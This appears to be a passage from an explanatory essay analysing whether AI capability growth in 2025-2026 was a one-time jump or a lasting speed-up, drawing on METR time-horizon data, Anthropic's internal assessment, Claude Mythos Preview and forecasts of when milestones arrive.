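A jump in the middle of the data can also look like a faster pace. Suppose capability doubles every four months for two years, with an additional fourfold jump halfway through. It then doubles eight times in 24 months. Someone who compares only the start and the end will calculate a doubling time of three months and expect the next six doublings to take 18 months, but they will take 24. METR's short doubling times since 2024 could contain this error, because the data covers the arrival of reasoning models.

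Epoch couldn't determine the new growth rate precisely, since several upward-curving lines also predicted well on individual measures. Its evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A single straight line fitted best on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't trained for those conditions. The test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily go undetected.

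### Could the gains from reasoning run out?

Toby Ord has argued that scaling up reinforcement learning and inference gives a one-time boost. Inference means running a trained model, and scaling it up means letting the model think longer about each answer.

Suppose a company's total training compute grows fivefold a year, and the company raises the share it uses for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over 18 months. Its compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 560-fold, or nine doublings. The share can't rise 50-fold again. If it stays at 50%, compute for reinforcement learning grows only 11-fold over the next 18 months, or three and a half doublings.

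Inference has a similar limit. A company can easily raise the cost of an answer from one cent to ten, but raising it from $10 to $100 is worthwhile for far fewer tasks, and the company pays that cost every time it runs the model.

A forum post on METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. The post compares METR's old growth rate, about 3.3-fold a year, with a new one of about tenfold, which means 1.9 times as many doublings a year. Two years at the new rate would put AI about 22 months ahead of the old trend. If growth were level-driven, AI would keep this lead after the pace fell back, and later milestones would come that much sooner.

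No clear sign of this slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when the reported doubling time of METR's horizon was still under four months. The argument could still be right, because the share of computing power going to reinforcement learning may only now be nearing its limit. A better test will be whether progress slows once that share stops rising.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) expresses this idea mathematically. Its simplest model fits a single S-curve to 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. Growth begins to slow at the curve's inflection point, 6 June 2025, where this type of S-curve is at half its ceiling. The best systems of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of only a few hours.

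Later systems soon far exceeded that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 four days before the paper's date, and later estimates put its horizon at 12 to 14 hours. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

The fit had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the paper cautions that the two fits aren't directly comparable. The first minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR's minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. Without the logarithm, a 20% error on a horizon of 150 minutes counts 22,500 times as much as a 20% error on a horizon of one minute, so the newest few systems determine almost the whole fit.

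Its second model multiplies separate S-curves for basic abilities and reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Each curve less than doubles after its inflection point. Without a new kind of breakthrough, the horizon would therefore grow less than fourfold after June 2026, and the milestone in the common example would never arrive.

This version is harder to rule out. Horizons rose from at least 16 hours in May to about a working week in November, a factor of 2.5 at most, and METR changed its tasks in between. Ge and colleagues mainly want to show that the same data can support a plateau. They don't claim a reliable forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

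### Claude Mythos Preview

The second speed-up became visible in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. The system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic's next model, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 AECI points a year. At that rate, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the trend, or less than a month ahead.

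These two results look like a jump without a change in pace. If Anthropic had started to progress twice as fast, a model released after Mythos Preview should also have been well above the old trend. But Opus 4.7 is a weak test of whether the pace changed. It belongs to a smaller class of models, and it came out only nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so researchers had little time to use Mythos Preview in its development.

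Anthropic's estimates from April show that a few data points can tell us little about whether progress jumped or sped up. When Anthropic assumed the trend changed slope at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. When it assumed the change came one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The second estimate attributes almost the entire gap between two models to a new rate of growth.

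In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered four explanations. First, Mythos Preview might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for one training run. Third, AI might have learned general skills that help with tasks of any length. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two most plausible at the time.

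The large training run would account for the whole head start. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Todd that the model was about five times larger. If it also took five times the computing power to train, and effective compute grows 30-fold a year as in the earlier example, the extra computing power is worth

ln 5 / ln 30 = 0.47 years,

or a little under six months. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* made the same kind of argument. A company that trains a larger class of model for the first time gets a one-time gain, and its smaller models can stay on their old trend.

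Such a gain may not last as long as an ordinary jump. Todd describes it as bringing future capabilities into the present. If a company spends next year's computing power on this year's model, it can't make the same increase again next year, and its lead shrinks as the old trend catches up. The lead lasts only if the company can keep training models that much larger than they would have been on the old trend.

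Todd also noted that outside estimates of Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's index put the model roughly on trend. A reader replied that these estimates were just conversions of Anthropic's own data. If so, Mythos Preview could be far above Anthropic's trend and close to the industry trend, as one would expect if Anthropic had been catching up.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. Over the next 11 weeks METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

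METR estimates that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that one year's progress on benchmarks equalled that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR also judges, more broadly, that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was, based partly on evidence that Anthropic didn't let it publish. Some of METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret that evidence.

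Unreleased models are the main reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was only a jump. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express, and METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4. After a jump, later models should stay about 5.8 points above the old trend, whereas at 1.9 times the old pace the gap should widen by about a point a month, to around 12 points by October. Zvi notes that adding the newest models raised the estimated pace to 1.9 times the old one, up from 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5.

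Three models are still very few, and the first one's score is hard to interpret. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, little more than a month of progress at the old pace. He suspects that the score understates the model's abilities because Anthropic built it for internal research and didn't give it many general skills.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) had an AI system redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fitted well. If the jump was worth five months, Anthropic would be about nine months ahead of the old trend by October, compared with 11 months on METR's account, which has a steady 1.9 times the old pace since the previous October. The two accounts also give similar forecasts. If the faster pace lasts, progress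 that would have taken 24 months at the old pace takes 14.7 months on dprkay's account and 12.6 on METR's. Both imply a much earlier milestone than a jump alone would.

METR concluded that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, which is evidence against one unusually large training run, though perhaps not conclusive. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have used as much compute as the trend predicted, while Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with less. In that case, Mythos Preview would look like a jump only in comparison with those two Opus models.

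### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. A pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR thinks other causes played a large part at first, in late 2025.

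The cause affects how long the new pace is likely to last. If AI tools caused the speedup, researchers will still have those tools next year, and probably better ones. A company that was catching up with its rivals will slow down once it reaches their level, and one that sped up by hiring faster or spending more has to keep increasing its hiring or spending to maintain the pace. dprkay points out that heavy users among OpenAI's researchers doubled their use of AI between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day at public prices. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings are affordable.

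Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt offers a way to check whether AI could have contributed this much. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimates that

speed of AI research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

He then assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from this research and one-third from larger training runs:

overall pace = 2/3 × speed of AI research + 1/3.

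With computing power held constant, his formulas give:

| How much faster AI makes the staff | Speed of AI research | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times, Greenblatt's own estimate for Mythos Preview | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 times, from Anthropic's staff survey on Mythos Preview | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 12 times, from staff polls on the best internal model in October | 3.9 | 2.9 |

In the spring, Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 was a good reason to think that AI hadn't caused the leap to Mythos Preview. To reach METR's 1.7 by October, AI would have had to make staff about 3.7 times as fast, which is less than a third of the speedup staff reported. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's productivity doesn't translate directly into faster progress for a company.

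In April, Anthropic used a model of its own research to estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the fourfold gain its staff reported. By that estimate, even the 12-fold gain reported in October couldn't have doubled the pace. Greenblatt, however, thinks a gain of about fivefold would be enough. How much of the acceleration came from AI therefore depends heavily on which model of research is right.

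The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reach a different view from METR. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. Of the 11 researchers quoted from METR's interviews, dprkay counts two who mention hiring as a main cause.

### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

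Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling these disagreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he says publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster too. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

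METR gives several reasons why its estimate could be too high. The AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved less on other work. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the figures may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would inflate the ratio. If the old pace was 20% higher than measured, for example, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

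METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, so an average since October 2025 would be below the current pace. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace. The AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. The pace could rise again if AI takes over more research tasks.

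METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view changed several times during the assessment.

The estimate also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which treat a doubling of the pace as a "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agrees that their risk of catastrophe was low. KSL reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

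### If the old pace returned tomorrow

Suppose a milestone is now 24 months away at the old pace. The table shows what METR's estimate implies, along with the two ends of its confidence interval:

| | 1.5 times the old pace | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start from the past year | 6 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| Remaining time if the old pace returns now | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
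| Remaining time if the faster pace lasts six more months | 21 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| Remaining time if the faster pace lasts | 16 months | 13 months | 9 months |

If progress returned to the old pace now, the milestone would be 24 months away, instead of the 35 it would have been without the past year's acceleration. If the faster pace lasts, the milestone is under 13 months away.

A forecaster who isn't sure which will happen should consider both dates. If they are equally likely, the average is about 18 months, but the milestone would arrive then only if the speed-up ended in about six months. For work that has to be ready before the milestone, such as a new safeguard, the 13-month case matters more than the average.

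The old pace in this table is from before October 2025, so a forecaster who divides the remaining time by 1.9 should use a doubling time measured before then.

### Other companies and real work

METR's figure applies to one company, and the best public models don't show the same acceleration. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about 13 months later, a gain of about 15 points a year, which is close to the earlier rate. The doubling time of METR's horizon also changed only modestly, from about four months to 3.6 months, though a trend fitted to several years of data is slow to reflect a recent change.

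Several things could explain why these figures differ from METR's. Public scores leave out unreleased models, and Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other multi-step tasks. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. If he is right, the date of a given milestone has moved up more for Anthropic's own models than for the industry's best system.

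Naam mainly objects that benchmarks overstate progress on real work. The 80% horizon at OpenAI is only about 16 minutes, even after he allows for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. It grew slowly between June and October, and Google's is even shorter.

This is good evidence that AI's level on real work is low, but weaker evidence about its pace. Google published figures for only one period, which can't show growth, so the evidence for slow growth comes from four months of OpenAI data. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable records, so his findings and METR's could both be right.

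OpenAI's figures also look different at lower reliability. METR's logistic curve can convert the rise in success from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour research tasks into doublings. If the 80% horizon is two doublings below the 50% horizon, as it was for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, the rise equals 1.5 doublings in seven months, or one every 4.6 months. But on OpenAI's real work the gap seems closer to four doublings, which means success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The same rise then equals about three doublings, or one every 2.3 months.

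This calculation assumes that the steepness of the curve stays constant and that researchers kept giving AI the same kinds of tasks. They may well have given it harder ones as it improved, which would hide some of the progress. So at 50% reliability, AI's progress on real work at OpenAI doesn't clearly lag behind the usual pace. The slow growth Naam found may apply mainly to milestones that require reliability.
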